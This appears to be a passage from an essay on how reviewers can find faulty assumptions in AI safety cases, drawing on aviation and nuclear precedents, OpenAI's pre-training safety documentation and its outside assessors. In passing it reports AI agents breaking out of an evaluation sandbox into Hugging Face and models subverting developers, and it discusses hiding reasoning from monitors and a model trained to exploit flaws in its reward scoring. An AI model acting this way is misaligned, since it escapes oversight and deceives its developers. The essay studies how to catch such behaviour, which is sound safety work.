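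The debate safety case from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) leaves some of these difficulties open. It claims that the main threat to successful training is a model that deliberately avoids trying certain strategies, but calls this claim "mostly a hunch" and leaves the box for evidence blank. It also lists as a defeater that training might get stuck on a poor strategy, and admits to having no good evidence against this. A reviewer can find these gaps in minutes, but would have to think of any defeaters that the safety case doesn't list.

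### What happened in older industries

In 2006 William Greenwell, John Knight and colleagues published a study of three real safety cases, two for changes to European air traffic control and one for a nuclear waste store in Switzerland. They found faulty reasoning in all three. Some arguments used irrelevant evidence, left out important evidence, or used words ambiguously. The study showed that serious organisations can publish safety cases with errors that a careful outsider can find. It didn't show that any of the three systems was unsafe, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

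Greenwell and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for reviewers. It includes circular argument, the fallacy closest to a moved difficulty. But a reviewer who looks only for fallacies can still miss a moved difficulty, because the reasoning may be valid and the difficulty may lie in a premise.

A disaster in the same year exposed a much worse failure. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod over the previous few years. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that preparing it had been the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

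He found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so producing the safety case became a paper exercise. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the safety case without reading BAE's reports.

The Nimrod safety case assumed what it was meant to establish. Asking for more defeaters probably wouldn't have helped, because there was already a long list of open hazards that nobody insisted on resolving.

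Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that the safety-case method itself encourages such failures. People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to explain away evidence that it isn't. She would rather engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe. She also pointed out that there was little evidence that safety cases make systems safer.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases" and making them shorter, easier to understand and less dependent on outside contractors. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who support the method, later proposed a version called Assurance 2.0, in which authors and reviewers search for defeaters and record how they dealt with each one. This is a good answer to Leveson's complaint about bias, provided that the people searching have enough time and independence. It doesn't answer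 her complaint about evidence. Serious accidents are rare, so it would take many systems and many years to see whether those with safety cases have fewer.

### What OpenAI asks for before training

OpenAI proposed a similar practice for its own training runs after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, argues that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Full safety cases are still a goal, because AI models behave in complicated new ways at each new level of capability. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company.

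In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi says the documentation should cover the model's alignment, its containment, the monitoring of its actions and the remaining risk. It should also include pre-mortems, in which people explain before a run why it might go wrong. The pre-mortems partly answer Leveson's criticism, because they make looking for failure part of the job. The research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist then have to approve the run. The blogger would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold every veto.

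A list of risks is different from a list of assumptions. "The agent might escape from its sandbox" is a risk, while "the monitor can read the agent's reasoning" is an assumption that must stay true for the rest of the argument to work. Pre-mortems may bring out such assumptions, but a reviewer needs to see each one written down, with the evidence for it and the name of whoever is responsible for it.

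A sandbox is meant to isolate an agent from the outside world, but the Hugging Face attack happened during an OpenAI evaluation that was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that the incident showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. This tests the assumption of isolation much more directly than before, but OpenAI drew the lesson from an attack on another company.

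#### If an assumption fails

The guidelines are fairly clear about misbehaviour during a run. A live monitor should alert someone on call and automatically pause the run before it does harm, while tamper-proof records let investigators work out what happened. The blogger's outline also includes rolling a model back, finding the cause, and publishing an account afterwards.

The outline objects that an attempt should count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This matters for finding assumptions because, if the safety case claims that a model won't try to escape, a blocked attempt refutes the claim as well as a successful one does.

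Some assumptions can also fail without an incident. Suppose researchers elsewhere publish a way for models to hide their reasoning from monitors. Nothing has gone wrong in the company's own runs, so no alarm goes off, but the evidence from its monitors is now much weaker. Someone has to notice the paper and reopen every safety case that relies on those monitors.

### Who outside the company sees the argument?

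Outside reviewers can assess a developer's whole argument. In 2025 Anthropic published a report arguing that the risk of sabotage by its models was very low. METR reviewed the report, agreed with the overall conclusion and published its disagreements with parts of the reasoning.

OpenAI divides the work among its first embedded assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 16 November 2026). According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their access can include model checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with researchers, depending on what each assessment needs.

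thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the terms in more detail. Transluce will receive safety-case documentation while it examines the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. However, its first assessment lasts only six weeks, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, which is less than it had proposed. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

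Apollo's assignment comes closest to reviewing a structured argument. It will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests don't elicit subversion.
3. The model has not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Any reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Much of the evidence for the second and third claims depends on the fourth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a model engages in subversion, and that the tests and monitors find nothing. That chance falls to about 1.1% if they would detect subversion 90% of the time, but only to about 8% if they would detect it 20% of the time. A reviewer looking for a moved difficulty should therefore want outsiders to assess the fourth claim separately.

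Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the principles OpenAI published in September also give the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

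Critics say this falls far short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

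Von Arx says employees "help you find your blind spots". This is important for finding assumptions because people who work on a system every day often know about conditions that nobody wrote down. An outsider who only reads the safety case may never learn of them.

The four assessments also don't check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, though the second blog post describes such checking as an outside evaluator's main job. The Nimrod safety case failed largely because people didn't do the work it was supposed to record, and an assessor who tests only models could miss a failure like that. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company in 2026. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that he blames the culture of moving quickly from launch to launch rather than a missing rule. OpenAI says it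 keeps strengthening its safety practices.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

The direct way to measure a review is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers find, as medical journals have done. In 2008 Sara Schroter and colleagues reported an experiment in which 607 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* received three papers, each with nine major planted errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of these errors in the first paper. Some of them then received training, but the averages for the next two papers were only 2.71 and 3.0.

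Three independent reviewers who each miss 71% of major errors would all miss a given error 36% of the time (0.71³) if every error were equally hard to see. Some errors are harder to see than others, so the real figure is probably higher. If half the errors were obvious to everyone and the other half invisible, adding reviewers wouldn't help.

In a planted-flaw test that Anthropic ran in 2025, researchers trained a language model to have the hidden objective of exploiting known flaws in the systems that score models during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. The fourth team, which had only an ordinary outside user's access and could not see the model's internals or training data, did not. One failure is weak evidence, but it supports the assessors who want more access.

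Neither experiment tested whether reviewers can find a faulty assumption in a safety argument. To test this, researchers could take several sound arguments, remove or weaken one necessary assumption in half of them, and ask reviewers which arguments still hold. The unaltered half would be a necessary control, because a reviewer who objects to eight of ten altered arguments has shown little ability to tell them apart if she also objects to seven of the ten sound ones. Some of the arguments should also have encouraging conclusions, because Irving warns that "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work".

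Two reviewers who work separately can roughly estimate how many faulty assumptions a real proposal contains. Suppose the first finds six and the second finds five, and three of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first one's six, so she probably found about half of all the faulty assumptions, which suggests a total of ten. Together they found eight, so about two remain. Engineers have used this method, borrowed from counting wild animals, to estimate how many bugs an inspection has missed.

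The estimate is too low if the reviewers tend to miss the same difficulties. Two copies of one AI model might return almost identical lists, and the formula would then put the number of missed difficulties near zero.
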